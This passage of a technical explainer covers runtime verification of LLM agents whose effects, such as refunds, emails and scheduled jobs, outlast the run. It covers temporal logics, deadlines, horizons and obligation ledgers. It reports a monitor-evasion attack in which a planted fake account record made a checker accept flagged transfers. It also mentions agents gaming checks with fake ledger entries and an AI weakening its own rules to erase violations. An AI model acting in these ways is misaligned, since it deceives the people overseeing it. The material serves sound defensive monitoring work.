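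At the end of a session, ContrAgent lists the guarantees that are still pending and prompts the agent to carry out the missing responses. This works for the paper's example, a confirmation that the agent must send after each refund. But the agent can't make a bank transfer arrive, and if it learns that a refund is still pending, it might issue another one. The paper doesn't report this happening, but the possibility is worth considering when writing a contract of this kind.

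ContrAgent can report an environment failure too early when the assumption half of a contract includes an outside service's promise, though that seems the natural place for it. For example, the shop might assume that the payment service eventually pays every refund it confirms. At 10:05 the trace contains a confirmation but no payment, so the assumption is false under the end-of-session rule. The contract becomes IDLE, which clears the agent, but ContrAgent also reports that the environment has failed, even though the payment service has until Thursday to pay.

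The formal model also has no position for a payment that arrives by itself, because every position is an action by the agent and a tool's result is attached to the call that produced it. The software has a predicate for the time elapsed since an event, but Xiao and colleagues leave clock time out of the formal model.

ContrAgent is effective at preventing forbidden calls. SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedures permit and some of which they forbid. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

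| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

They also replayed 4,464 traces from *τ²-bench*, a customer-service benchmark whose score depends only on the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a policy rule. Most of that gap comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Even so, a correct final database was a poor indicator of whether the agent had followed the procedure.

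Both sets of results mostly concern whether a call was allowed, given what came before it. Xiao and colleagues prove that live checking and replay reach the same conclusion for safety guarantees if the contract's assumption holds. An "eventually" guarantee needs an additional check when the session ends, and whether that is the right moment to check matters only for this kind of guarantee.

### Whose record has ended?

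The case for LTLf is largely practical. Developers who compare or train models need a definite verdict on every run, because "inconclusive" verdicts can't be used for ranking. LTLf always gives a definite verdict, and it is always the same for the same trace.

Computing the verdict also takes little time. Software can translate an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace once from start to finish. In the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but reading a trace takes time proportional to the trace's length. In a replay of attacks on GPT-4o, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for defences that use a classifier or another language model.

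For many rules, LTLf also gives the right answer. If an agent has to close a file, cite a source or send a confirmation before it finishes, and it doesn't, it has broken the rule regardless of what happens later.

The objection is that the process an agent starts continues after its run ends. De Giacomo and colleagues justify finite traces on the grounds that a business case reaches an ending state. In the shop, the case is the return of the coffee machine, which ends when the customer has her money and the warehouse has the machine. The agent's four-minute run is one step in that case. If the shop kept a trace of the return rather than of the run, LTLf would give the correct verdict on the payment property, but only after the case had closed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which record should count as finished, rather than about the logic.

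A shop that needs some answer at 10:05 can report the RV-LTL value instead of a plain pass or fail. This takes little extra work, because De Giacomo and colleagues show that one automaton can produce all four values if each state is labelled with whether it accepts the trace so far and whether a continuation could reverse that. A reader who sees "temporarily violated" rather than "false" knows that someone should look again.

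De Giacomo and colleagues also use these values to write metaconstraints, which are rules about the state of other rules. LTLf cannot in general describe the unfinished traces that might still come to satisfy one of its formulas, so they use LDLf, an extension with regular expressions that is no harder to compute with. They built the method into ProM, a set of tools for analysing business processes. Some metaconstraints apply only while another rule is in a given state. For example, the shop could require that, while the payment property is temporarily violated, no message tells the customer that the money has been paid. A checker can test this at 10:05 because it concerns only messages already in the trace.

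A compensation constraint takes effect when another rule is permanently violated. For example, if the refund can no longer be paid, the shop must send the money by manual transfer. The choice of when to end the record can therefore change how much the shop pays. While the record is open, a payment is still possible, so the payment property is never permanently violated and the manual transfer never becomes due, even if the bank rejected the refund weeks ago. If the shop closes the record at 10:05 on Monday, the manual transfer becomes due at once, and the customer receives another 120 euros on Thursday.

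## How long must a specification wait for an effect?

No finite record can refute "eventually paid", because the payment could still come later. If the shop's rule is instead that a refund arrives within three days, a record that runs past 10:02 on Thursday without a payment shows that the rule was broken. The deadline also sets how long a checker must wait for a final verdict. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and some effects of an agent's work have no natural time limit.

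Metric temporal logic (MTL) expresses deadlines by attaching a time interval to the operators F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F[a,b] φ is true now if φ holds at some event between a and b time units from now. G[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at every event in that interval. The shop's rule that every scheduled refund must be paid within three days becomes G(refund scheduled → F[0,3 days] refund paid).

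Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, work out which MTL formulas a finite record can settle. They first rewrite every G as "not eventually not", and every "if A then B" as "not (A and not B)". They then count how many negations enclose each "eventually" operator that has no time limit. If every count is even, a finite record can prove the formula whenever it is true. If every count is odd, a finite record can refute the formula whenever it is false.

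The untimed payment rule becomes ¬F(scheduled ∧ ¬F paid). The outer F is under one negation and the inner F is under two, so the formula fails both tests. Putting a deadline on the inner F removes it from the count. Only the outer F remains, under one negation, so the rule becomes refutable.

| Rule | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F(this refund paid) | Yes, once the money arrives | No |
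| F[0,3 days](this refund paid) | Yes, once the money arrives | Yes, after three days |
| G(refund scheduled → F refund paid) | No | No |
| G(refund scheduled → F[0,3 days] refund paid) | No | Yes |
| G[0,4 minutes](refund scheduled → F[0,3 days] refund paid) | Yes | Yes |

The last rule is the most useful version for scoring. It covers only refunds that the agent schedules during its four-minute run, so a checker that waits long enough always gets a definite answer.

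### Computing the horizon

"Long enough" has an exact value, called the formula's horizon. This is the length of record, measured from the starting moment, that a checker may need in the worst case. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, and Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, compute it by the same recursion. Writing h for the horizon:

- h(p) = 0, if p is a fact about the present moment;
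- h(¬φ) = h(φ);
- h(φ ∧ ψ) = h(φ ∨ ψ) = the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ);
- h(F[a,b] φ) = h(G[a,b] φ) = b + h(φ).

The checker evaluates both parts of an "and" from the same moment, so it only has to wait as long as the slower part requires. A timed "eventually" adds its upper bound to the wait because φ may become true only at the last permitted moment, and the checker may then have to wait another h(φ) to confirm it.

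Suppose the shop wants the refund paid within three days and a notice from the bank within two days of the payment. The formula for one refund is F[0,3](paid ∧ F[0,2] notice), with times in days.

1. The notice is a present fact, so its horizon is 0.
2. F[0,2] notice has a horizon of 2 + 0 = 2 days.
3. "Paid and F[0,2] notice" has a horizon of max(0, 2) = 2 days.
4. The whole formula has a horizon of 3 + 2 = 5 days.

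The shop puts G[0,4 minutes] in front to cover every refund in the run, which adds the length of the run to the horizon. The horizon now ends five days and four minutes after 10:00 on Monday, at 10:04 on Saturday. The agent scheduled its only refund at 10:02, so the answer will be available at 10:02 on Saturday, but the horizon has to allow for a refund scheduled in the last second of the run.

The horizon depends only on the formula, so a developer can compute it before the agent starts. According to *mstlo* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool, the horizon sets how much data a monitor that delays its verdicts must keep in the worst case, so the developer can also plan storage in advance. Some verdicts can come early. For example, if the payment and the notice both arrive on Tuesday, a monitor can give its verdict then instead of waiting until Saturday.

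MTL counts elapsed time, but businesses often count working days. τ-bench's shop policy allows seven business days for a refund, which is 9 to 11 calendar days depending on the starting weekday, or more with public holidays. A developer who writes this deadline as F[0,7 days] will count some on-time refunds as late.

### Where time limits come from

Technical standards set some limits. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines how mail servers exchange messages. A server that replies "250 OK" to a message accepts responsibility for delivering it or passing it on. If delivery fails later, the server must send a notice to the return address.

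A mail server that cannot deliver a message keeps trying. *RFC5321 SMTP Cleanup* (2011), a mailing-list post about the standard, quotes the standard's rule that the time before giving up "generally needs to be at least 4-5 days". It also notes that another section uses three days as an example of a normal timeout. An older version of the rule, reproduced in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, has the same give-up time and recommends waiting at least 30 minutes between attempts. The older version also requires that operators be able to change the settings.

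The standard therefore recommends only a minimum, so the shop has to find out how long its own mail provider keeps trying. If the provider gives up after five days, the email with the return instructions could still go out on Saturday morning. The failure notice is also an email and could spend another five days in a queue, so the shop might not hear of the failure for ten days.

Even then, the absence of a failure notice doesn't prove that the message was delivered. If a notice can't be delivered, the standard forbids sending another to report that failure. Klensin also acknowledges that some servers discard mail without telling the sender, a practice he calls extremely dangerous. The IETF's *Protocol Action* announces the approval of a revised mail standard, so developers should check these figures against the version in force.

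The other effects in the shop example get their limits from contracts and providers' settings, which vary:

| Effect | Who sets the limit | When the time starts | Latest time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email delivered | The mail provider; the standard recommends at least 4–5 days of attempts | 10:03, when the email enters the queue | Saturday, 10:03, with a five-day setting |
| Notice of failed delivery | The provider whose server sends the notice | When the first server gives up | Thursday of the following week, with two five-day settings |
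| Refund paid | The shop's promise or its contract with the payment service | 10:02, when the agent schedules it | Thursday, 10:02 |
| Refund returned by the bank | The rules of the payment system | When the payment service sends the money | Depends on the payment system |
| Webhook delivered | The provider's schedule for repeated attempts | When the goods reach the warehouse | Unknown until the goods arrive |
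| Card payment disputed | The card network's rules | Depends on the reason for the dispute | Depends on the network |
| Customer sends the machine back | The shop's returns policy, if it has a cut-off date | Depends on the policy | None without a cut-off date |

A provider may stop sending the webhook after a fixed number of attempts, but it makes the first attempt only when the parcel arrives. The wait can therefore last several weeks even if the retry schedule is short.

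These limits also differ in what can happen after they pass. Once a mail server stops retrying, it will not deliver the email. If the refund deadline passes without payment, the shop has broken its promise, but the money can still arrive on Friday. On Thursday a checker can give a final verdict on the promise but can't yet determine whether the customer will be paid. For that, the evaluator needs a separate number, the effect horizon, which is the length of time after an action during which its effects are counted.

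### Delays without a fixed limit

No standard or contract determines when a customer reads an email and posts a parcel. For effects like this, the evaluator can choose an effect horizon from the distribution of past delays and accept that some effects will occur after it. The number missed depends heavily on the slowest cases, which cannot be inferred from the typical delay.

Two kinds of effect might each have a median delay of one day. In the first, delays are exponential. Half of the outstanding effects arrive each day, so the share that takes longer than t days is 2^(−t). In the second, that share is 1/(1 + t), which makes the distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays remain fairly common.

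| Days waited | Still to come, exponential | Still to come, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 30 | Less than 0.000001% | 3.2% |
| 99 | Practically none | 1% |

The evaluator has to wait 6.6 days in the first case and 99 days in the second to miss only 1% of effects. A one-week wait misses less than 1% of effects in the first case and one in eight in the second, but an evaluator who looked only at the first day's data could not tell the two cases apart.

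If an effect has not arrived after seven days, the median remaining wait is still one day with exponential delays, but it is eight days with the heavy tail and grows with the time already waited. The heavy tail also has no finite average delay, so the average a shop computes from its records will tend to rise the longer it keeps watching.

### Effects that have not happened yet

Past delays are hard to measure because some effects haven't happened yet. If a customer received her instructions four days ago and has not sent the parcel, the shop knows only that her delay exceeds four days. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Counting it as "no parcel" makes returns look rarer than they are, while dropping it removes slow customers from the data and makes delays look shorter.

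Advertisers have the same problem. A person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week, and the advertiser wants to update its predictions before then. A standard way to model such delayed conversions is to estimate two things together: the probability p that the purchase ever happens, and the distribution of the delay if it does. Let f(d) be the probability density of a delay of d days, and S(e) the probability that a delay exceeds e days. Each click then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood, the quantity that the model is fitted to maximise:

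- a purchase after d days contributes p × f(d);
- no purchase after e days contributes (1 − p) + p × S(e), because the person may never buy or may buy later.

The shop can use the same model to estimate whether a missing parcel is still coming. Suppose that a proportion p = 80% of customers who ask to return something eventually do so. If no parcel has arrived after seven days, the probability that it is still coming is p × S(7) ÷ (1 − p + p × S(7)), which is about 3% with the exponential delays above and 33% with the heavy tail.

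The model also corrects comparisons between old and recent runs. If the agent handled 100 returns seven days ago and 100 more yesterday, with exponential delays, the shop would expect about 79.4 parcels from the first group and 40 from the second. That is 60% of the 200 returns, even though the true rate is 80%. The shop can correct this by dividing the parcels received by the number it would expect by now if every customer eventually sent one. The divisor is 99.2 + 50 = 149.2, and 119.4 ÷ 149.2 gives 80% again.

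The correction requires knowing the delay distribution, and recent data can't show its tail. If the shop has only watched for 30 days, it can't distinguish customers who never return anything from those who take two months. Different pairs of p and S fit the same 30 days of data almost equally well.

Pooling everyone into one distribution can also hide a slow group. Lanotte argues that a high overall success rate for timed rules can conceal systematic failures in the cases the designer most wants to protect, so he requires separate evidence for those cases before a revised rule takes effect. His experiments use synthetic data, but the same problem can occur with refunds. If 95% of refunds go to cards and arrive on time, the overall on-time rate is still 95% even when every refund to a bank account is late.

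### Jobs that repeat or renew themselves

No fixed horizon is long enough to check an agent that sets up a daily digest, because there is no last digest. A checker can still test each digest separately, for example with G(digest due → F[0,1 hour] digest sent), which requires every digest to be sent within an hour of being due. The checker can judge each digest within that hour, but it can never give the rule as a whole a final pass.

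Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* documents an agent scheduler that supports recurring, interval and one-time jobs. By default, if the service misses a one-time job's scheduled time, it can start the job up to ten minutes late, and a run times out after an hour. Without retries, the result should therefore be known within 70 minutes of the scheduled time. Anything the job sends, such as an email, then has its own delay.

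The documentation describes no end date for the other two kinds. The scheduler pauses a job after ten failed runs in a row, but a job that keeps succeeding continues even if nobody wants what it does anymore. The time before a pause depends on the job's interval. A job that runs every 30 minutes reaches its tenth failure four and a half hours after its first, while a monthly job takes nine months.

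A check can also run too late, when the evidence is already gone. By default the scheduler keeps only the last 100 runs of each job. A job that runs every 30 minutes reaches that limit in about two days, so if such a job was created on Monday, by Thursday a checker could no longer see what it did on its first day.

Some jobs create further jobs. Suppose the support agent schedules a reminder for next week, and the reminder job sends an email and schedules another reminder for a week later. If each reminder runs d days after it is scheduled, the kth runs k × d days after the agent schedules the first. Four weekly reminders take 28 days, so if the last email is allowed five more days, the specification must wait 33 days.

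If each job always schedules another after a delay d greater than zero, no finite horizon H is long enough. The whole chain starts again after each wait, so H would have to equal d + H. If each job creates two others, the number of jobs also doubles with each generation, so a first generation of two jobs leads to 1,024 jobs in the tenth.

The obvious remedy is an expiry date, after which a job no longer runs. The horizon is then the time to expiry plus the longest delay of anything the last run can start. Each new job in a chain has to inherit the original date, because a weekly chain would never expire if every job received a fresh 30 days when it was created.

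Mail servers use a counter for a similar purpose. Each server that handles a message adds a "Received" line, and RFC 5321 recommends that servers counting these lines to detect loops allow at least 100 before they reject a message. A chain of weekly jobs would need a much lower limit, since it would run for almost two years before reaching 100. An expiry date limits how long a chain can run but not how many generations it can have, so a job that renews itself every minute can do a great deal before that date. A chain with both limits is easier to control, though branching jobs also need a limit on their total number.

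Expiry can also cause problems. A digest that people rely on stops if nobody renews it, and the harm is greater if the expired job was a safeguard, such as one that removes temporary access rights. For safeguards, warning the owner before the job expires matters more than keeping its lifetime short.

### Waiting too short and waiting too long

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review methods for discouraging AI systems from causing large side effects, and discuss the choice of time window. Some of these methods compare what happens after an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The window for this comparison must be long enough to include delayed impacts, and an agent that plans only to the end of a fixed window can still cause harm after it. For example, an agent judged on seven days of refunds has no incentive to avoid a failure on the eighth day.

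A very long window includes effects that nobody could have predicted. Naiff and Goel point out that almost any action eventually has such effects. Lifting a finger, for example, can affect the weather and, through it, which people are later born. They conclude that a measure of impact should count predictable effects. This is a reason not to hold the shop's agent responsible for everything the customer does in the following year.

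A long window can also reward an agent for reversing old changes. Undoing a recent change is often desirable, as when a robot closes the door it opened, but after a long time other people may have made plans that depend on the change, so undoing it can hurt them.

A longer wait also means that the evaluator must store records for longer and that developers may not learn about mistakes until they have replaced the agent. In the heavy-tailed example, reducing the missed effects from 12.5% to 1% takes another 92 days. A simulated clock can shorten the wait in a test, but not when the agent serves a real customer.

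One waiting period for every effect would therefore be a poor compromise. The shop could wait three days for the refund, ten for a failed email and perhaps a month for the parcel, and state the period with each result. A record can support the claim "No duplicate refund within seven days", and readers can see that it doesn't cover anything later.

The shop may learn that a limit was wrong while refunds are still pending. In Lanotte's scheme, each pending case keeps the version of the rule under which it began. A refund scheduled on Monday under a three-day limit keeps that limit even if the shop changes it to five days on Tuesday. This matters most when an AI system proposes the changes, because Lanotte warns that a system free to rewrite its own rules can eliminate violations by weakening the rules.

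### Timed rules on recorded agent traces

Researchers have begun to apply metric temporal logic (MTL) to the records of language-model agents. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. That logic extends MTL with variables, so a rule can connect an approval to a particular payment or customer. They replayed recorded runs without running any agent.

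Kekatos and colleagues' main rules required approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack chains in a collection called STAC. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes planted text meant to mislead agents, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

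None of the three attack collections they examined contains real timestamps. They therefore wrote their own short logs to test three timed rules:

| Rule | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting data requires consent from the past 24 hours | Consent 12 hours earlier | Consent 48 hours earlier |
| A device may act at most twice within 6 hours | Actions at hours 30, 33 and 40 | Third action at hour 5, after actions at hours 0 and 2 |
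| Executing a command requires authorisation from the past 8 hours | Authorisation 6 hours earlier | Authorisation 40 hours earlier |

MonPoly returned different verdicts on the same action depending only on the elapsed time. This shows that the language can express time-dependent rules, but, as Kekatos and colleagues say, it is not evidence of how often agents break them.

All three rules depend only on past events. When the agent tries to export data, the log already shows whether consent was given, so the future horizon is zero and a safeguard could block the call immediately if consent is missing. The shop's refund rule depends on later events, so a safeguard has nothing to block at 10:02.

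MonPoly can handle forward deadlines. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, compared it with their own monitor on banking rules, one of which requires a report within three time units of any transaction above 2,000 dollars. MonPoly accepts such a rule because its future operator has an upper bound. The refund rule has the same form, but checking it on an agent's records would require several things that the attack collections lack:

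- **Timestamps.** The order of the calls does not show whether three days have passed.
- **Events from after the run.** The payment service has to write to the same log, with an identifier that connects the payment to the refund.
- **An event after the deadline.** MonPoly reports a missed deadline only when it receives an event with a later timestamp. If nothing enters the log after Thursday morning, it reports nothing, so the shop needs a regular clock event.
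- **Evidence that no message is missing.** A lost payment notice looks the same as a missing payment. Basin and colleagues number each component's messages so that their monitor can detect gaps, and it withholds a verdict while a gap could change the answer.

A payment notice can also arrive late for a payment made on time. Basin and colleagues' monitor uses the time when each event happened and accepts messages in any order. In their tests on synthetic logs of about 6,000 events, delays that scrambled the order raised the processing time for the reporting rule from about 1 second to 3.5 seconds. MonPoly, another monitor, was much faster on the rules it could express, but it requires messages in order.

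The log also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allowed transfers only to payees already known from the trace. By planting one line that looked like an account record, they made the monitor accept 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. The attack stopped working when the rule counted a payee as known only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. A refund checker would need similar protection, or an email containing the words "refund paid" might count as meeting the deadline.

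Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, actor, object and session. These fields would be easy to add and would make the backward-looking rules testable on real traces. For the refund, the shop would also have to keep the log open until Thursday.

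## Can a trace record what is still owed when the run ends?

Keeping a log open until Thursday helps only if somebody knows what to look for in it. When the support agent stops at 10:04, its trace could list everything still due, with an owner and a deadline for each item. These items are pending obligations, meaning they are on record as due and nobody has yet fulfilled, cancelled or breached them. A checker could use the list to see whether anyone is responsible for the refund, though not whether it will arrive.

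### Three meanings of "pending"

Developers call at least three different things "pending" when an agent stops:

- **An unfinished duty.** The agent still has to do something itself before it may stop, such as telling the customer how much money she will get.
- **A launched effect.** The agent has done its part and the result comes later, like the refund on Thursday.
- **A lasting prohibition.** Nobody may refund the same order twice, and that remains true after the agent has stopped.

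An agent with an unfinished duty should keep working. When an agent has already set an effect in motion, such as a payment, someone only needs to watch for that effect, and an agent that tries to complete it may send the money twice. A prohibition requires no action, but the agent can't enforce it after stopping, so another system has to.

### Conditions now and obligations later

Security researchers worked on such lists well before language-model agents existed. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of condition on access to personal data. A provision concerns the past or present, for example that the person asking is a statistician, so the program that grants access, called a reference monitor, can check it immediately. An obligation concerns the future, for example that the recipient must delete the data within 90 days. It must also be binding, either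 because the recipient has agreed to it or because a law imposes it.

In the shop, a rule that a manager must approve large refunds is a provision. The payment is an obligation, which the payment service took on when it confirmed the request at 10:02.

Hilty and colleagues sort obligations by how long they last and whether the monitor can observe them:

| | Monitor can observe it | Monitor can't observe it |
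|---|---|---|
| Ends at a set time | Pay a fee within a set number of days | Delete the data within 90 days |
| Has no set end | Request a fresh copy at least every 30 days | Never pass the data on |

To deal with an obligation that it can't observe, the monitor can reserve the right to collect evidence. In their example, agency A gives data to agency B and can't see whether B deletes it:

1. Before A grants access, B agrees to an audit and a penalty. This agreement is a provision, so A can check it immediately.
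2. On day 90, A asks a trusted auditor whether B has deleted the data.
3. The auditor replies within a day, and A penalises B if the data still exist.

This works only if the auditor can tell whether B kept a copy. If A audits only some cases, the rule also depends on how much the threat of an audit deters B. The monitor could instead require B to deliver evidence, or allow the data to be used only inside software that restricts copying. The shop can use both kinds of evidence. The payment service can send a notice of each payment, and the shop can ask the mail provider for its delivery log.

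An obligation should also cover only what its owner controls. One policy in the paper requires B to keep its copy less than 30 days old, but B can't make A send a new one. Hilty and colleagues therefore require B to request a copy every 30 days and to install each copy it receives. By the same reasoning, the support agent can be obliged to submit a correct refund request, but not to ensure that the money arrives.

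### Will the owner still have permission?

An obligation can have an owner and a deadline and still be impossible to perform. *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2006) examines this problem. It describes an obligation by the person or program that owes it, the action, the objects of the action and a time window. An obligation assigned after its deadline is invalid. Any other obligation is pending until the owner fulfils it, and is violated if the window closes first.

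Xu and Fong (2012), in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring*, require a deadline for every obligation, for the same reason that the refund rule needed one, and pair it with a penalty. A program may be unable to enforce "return book eventually", but it can enforce a three-week limit followed by a charge of one dollar a day.

No system can force people to meet their obligations. Irwin and colleagues therefore ask only that a failure be clearly somebody's fault. They call a state accountable if everyone will have the permissions they need, provided that everyone else meets their own obligations. This has two versions:

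- **Strong accountability:** the owner can act at any moment in the time window, whenever the others choose to act within theirs.
- **Weak accountability:** the owner can act at the deadline, if not before.

In one example, Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20, and Bob must give her permission to read it between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at 12 and Bob plans to act at 14, she fails even though neither has done anything wrong, so the state isn't strongly accountable. It is weakly accountable, because if Alice still lacks permission at 20, Bob is at fault.

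Now suppose the support agent leaves behind a job of its own instead of using the payment service's scheduler. The job must transfer the 120 euros between 10:02 on Monday and 10:02 on Thursday, but it uses the agent's credential, which expires after an hour, at 11:02 on Monday.

| Arrangement | Strongly accountable? | Weakly accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires on Monday and nobody has to renew it | No | No |
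| Finance staff must issue a new one by Wednesday at 17:00, valid until Friday | No, the job might try on Tuesday | Yes |
| The same, but the job's window opens on Thursday at 9:00 | Yes | Yes |

At 10:05 on Monday, a checker can detect the fault in the first arrangement by comparing the expiry time with the deadline, without any information about what happens on Thursday. In the other two, a missing credential on Thursday would be the finance staff's responsibility.

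Irwin and colleagues also mention a weaker standard, under which the owner only has to be able to act at some moment in the window. They suggest it for automated agents that keep checking whether they can act yet. The first arrangement meets this standard because the job could pay before 11:02 on Monday, but this doesn't help if the job is set to start on Thursday.

Irwin and colleagues give fast methods for checking a large pool of obligations when fulfilling one obligation never creates another, nobody loses a permission and the order of actions doesn't matter. If any of these conditions fails, the problem becomes intractable in the worst case. An expiring credential breaks the second condition because its holder loses a permission. They also give a method for a realistic exception, in which obligations may grant and revoke permissions but not create further obligations. The shop could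 use that method by entering the expiry as a revocation due at 11:02.

Without restrictions, no program can give the right answer in every case. Irwin and colleagues prove this by encoding an arbitrary computation as a chain of obligations, each of which creates the next. Jobs that renew themselves have the same structure, which is another reason to limit them.

### The life cycle of a commitment

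The webhook in the shop example doesn't fit a simple list of things due, because nothing is due until the parcel arrives. Research on commitments between software agents covers such cases. In the account by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, a debtor promises a creditor to bring something about if a condition comes true. Suppose the warehouse promises the shop to update the stock record within an hour, if the parcel arrives within 30 days. The commitment can then be:

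- **conditional:** the parcel hasn't arrived, so nothing is due;
- **detached:** the parcel has arrived and the update is due;
- **satisfied:** the warehouse has updated the record;
- **violated:** the hour has passed without an update, or the warehouse has withdrawn its promise after the parcel arrived;
- **expired:** 30 days have passed without a parcel, and nobody is at fault;
- **terminated:** the warehouse withdrew before the parcel arrived, or the shop released it from the promise.

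At 10:05 on Monday, the webhook's commitment is conditional, while the payment service's commitment to pay the refund is detached. A conditional commitment needs time limits for both the condition and the response. If the condition has no time limit, the commitment could stay on the list forever.

Telang and colleagues add a second type, the maintenance commitment, for conditions that the debtor must keep true. For example, a shop might commit to keeping a return label valid until the parcel arrives. If the label stops working and the shop replaces it, the shop hasn't violated the commitment. A rule that the label is "always" valid would have been permanently violated when the label stopped working. A ban on duplicate refunds needs the stricter "always" rule.

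They also use "pending" for a commitment that someone has suspended, so software that combines these ideas has to define the word carefully.

### What remains of a rule after each event

A checker can compute part of the list from the shop's rules. Formula progression, a technique used in automated planning, reads a trace one event at a time. After each event it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The result is the residual formula. The main steps are:

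- A fact about the present becomes "true" or "false".
- F φ becomes "φ progressed, or F φ", because φ either happens now or still has to happen.
- G φ becomes "φ progressed, and G φ", because φ must hold now and must keep holding.
- F[0,b] φ becomes "φ progressed, or F[0,b − d] φ", where d is the time until the next event. If d is greater than b, the second half is false.

The checker keeps "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" in place and rewrites the parts they apply to. Hilty and colleagues define a time limit with the same countdown. If a message must arrive within three steps, one step without it leaves two. If the message still hasn't arrived after the step on which none are left, the obligation is violated.

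Let R be the refund rule, G(refund scheduled → F[0,3 days] refund paid). At 10:02, the checker progresses it as follows:

1. R becomes the progressed version of "refund scheduled → F[0,3 days] refund paid", and R.
2. The agent schedules a refund at this event, so the "if" part is true and only F[0,3 days] refund paid remains to be progressed.
3. No payment occurs at this event, so the payment must still come in the time that remains.

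| Time | Event | Residual formula |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The customer writes | R |
| Monday, 10:02 | The agent schedules the refund | F[0, 3 days] refund paid, and R |
| Monday, 10:05 | The checker reads the trace | F[0, 2 days 23 h 57 min] refund paid, and R |
| Thursday, 9:30 | The money arrives | R |
| Thursday, 10:03, if no money has arrived | The clock passes the deadline | False |

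The whole trace satisfies the original rule exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the residual formula. The shop could therefore store Monday's residual formula and continue checking from it on Thursday without rereading the old trace.

The residual formula still lacks some of the information needed to serve as the list. If the agent schedules two refunds, both leave "refund paid", and a single payment would satisfy both, so each refund needs its own identifier. The formula also doesn't distinguish a confirmation the agent forgot to send from a payment in transit, since both must "eventually" happen. It doesn't record who owns an obligation or provide a way to cancel one. A prohibition such as G(no duplicate refund) progresses to itself as long as nobody breaks it.

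### An obligation ledger

A ledger can add the missing information. The scheme below is a synthesis of the ideas above. It isn't a published standard, and the experiments on agents described further on test only parts of it. It uses five kinds of event:

- **Incur** opens an entry, with an identifier, what is due, the owner, the deadline, the means of cancelling and the evidence that will count as fulfilment.
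- **Discharge** closes the entry because that evidence has arrived.
- **Cancel** closes it because someone with the authority to do so has withdrawn it.
- **Transfer** gives it to a new owner, and takes effect only when the new owner accepts.
- **Breach** records that the deadline has passed without a discharge or cancellation.

The trace contains the events up to 10:04, and the shop adds later events to the same ledger. A clock has to trigger the breach event. In the example, the agent incurs the refund entry at 10:02 and transfers it to the finance staff at 10:03, because someone has to be available on Thursday in case the bank rejects the refund. The 30-day and one-year limits below are invented.

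| What is due | Owner | Deadline | How to cancel | Monday, 10:05 | Thursday, 10:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer the amount | The agent | Before it stops | Not applicable | Discharged | Discharged |
| Refund of 120 euros arrives | Finance staff | Thursday, 10:02 | In the payment service's schedule | Pending | Discharged at 9:30 |
| Check for a failed-delivery notice | Support desk | Thursday of next week | Remove the email from the queue | Pending | Pending |
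| Update stock when the parcel arrives | Warehouse staff | One hour after arrival; expires in 30 days | Delete the webhook | Conditional | Conditional |
| Decide what to do if no parcel has come | Finance staff | In 30 days | Close the return | Pending | Pending |
| No second refund for this order | Payments administrator | When the shop archives the order, in a year | Change the payment system's rule | In force | In force |

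The customer has no obligation in this ledger, because she is free to keep the machine. The finance staff are obliged to make the shop's decision about a missing parcel. The prohibition belongs to whoever controls the payment system. Irwin and colleagues note that a centralised system can usually enforce a prohibition directly by turning it into an access rule, but can't do the same for a duty to act.

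If the bank rejects the transfer, the refund entry changes to "breached" at 10:02 on Thursday, and the finance staff get a new entry for a manual payment. Before paying, they should make sure that the original transfer can no longer go through.

### What a checker can establish at 10:05

With the ledger, a checker can test a new kind of property when the agent stops, namely that every outstanding obligation has an owner and a deadline. It reads the trace once, adding a row for each obligation the agent incurs, updating the row when ownership changes, and removing it when the obligation is discharged or cancelled. It then looks for missing owners or deadlines in the remaining rows.

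The verdict is final because it depends only on Monday's ledger, which doesn't change if the customer closes her bank account on Tuesday. A verdict on "the refund is paid" would depend on whether she closes the account.

An agent could pass this check by writing "finance, 2099" in every row. A useful version therefore has further requirements:

- The owner has accepted the entry and is not the run that has just ended.
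- The deadline is in the future and within a limit that the shop has set for that kind of obligation.
- The owner will have the necessary permissions at the deadline, if everyone else does their part.
- The entry gives a means of cancelling, or states that none exists.

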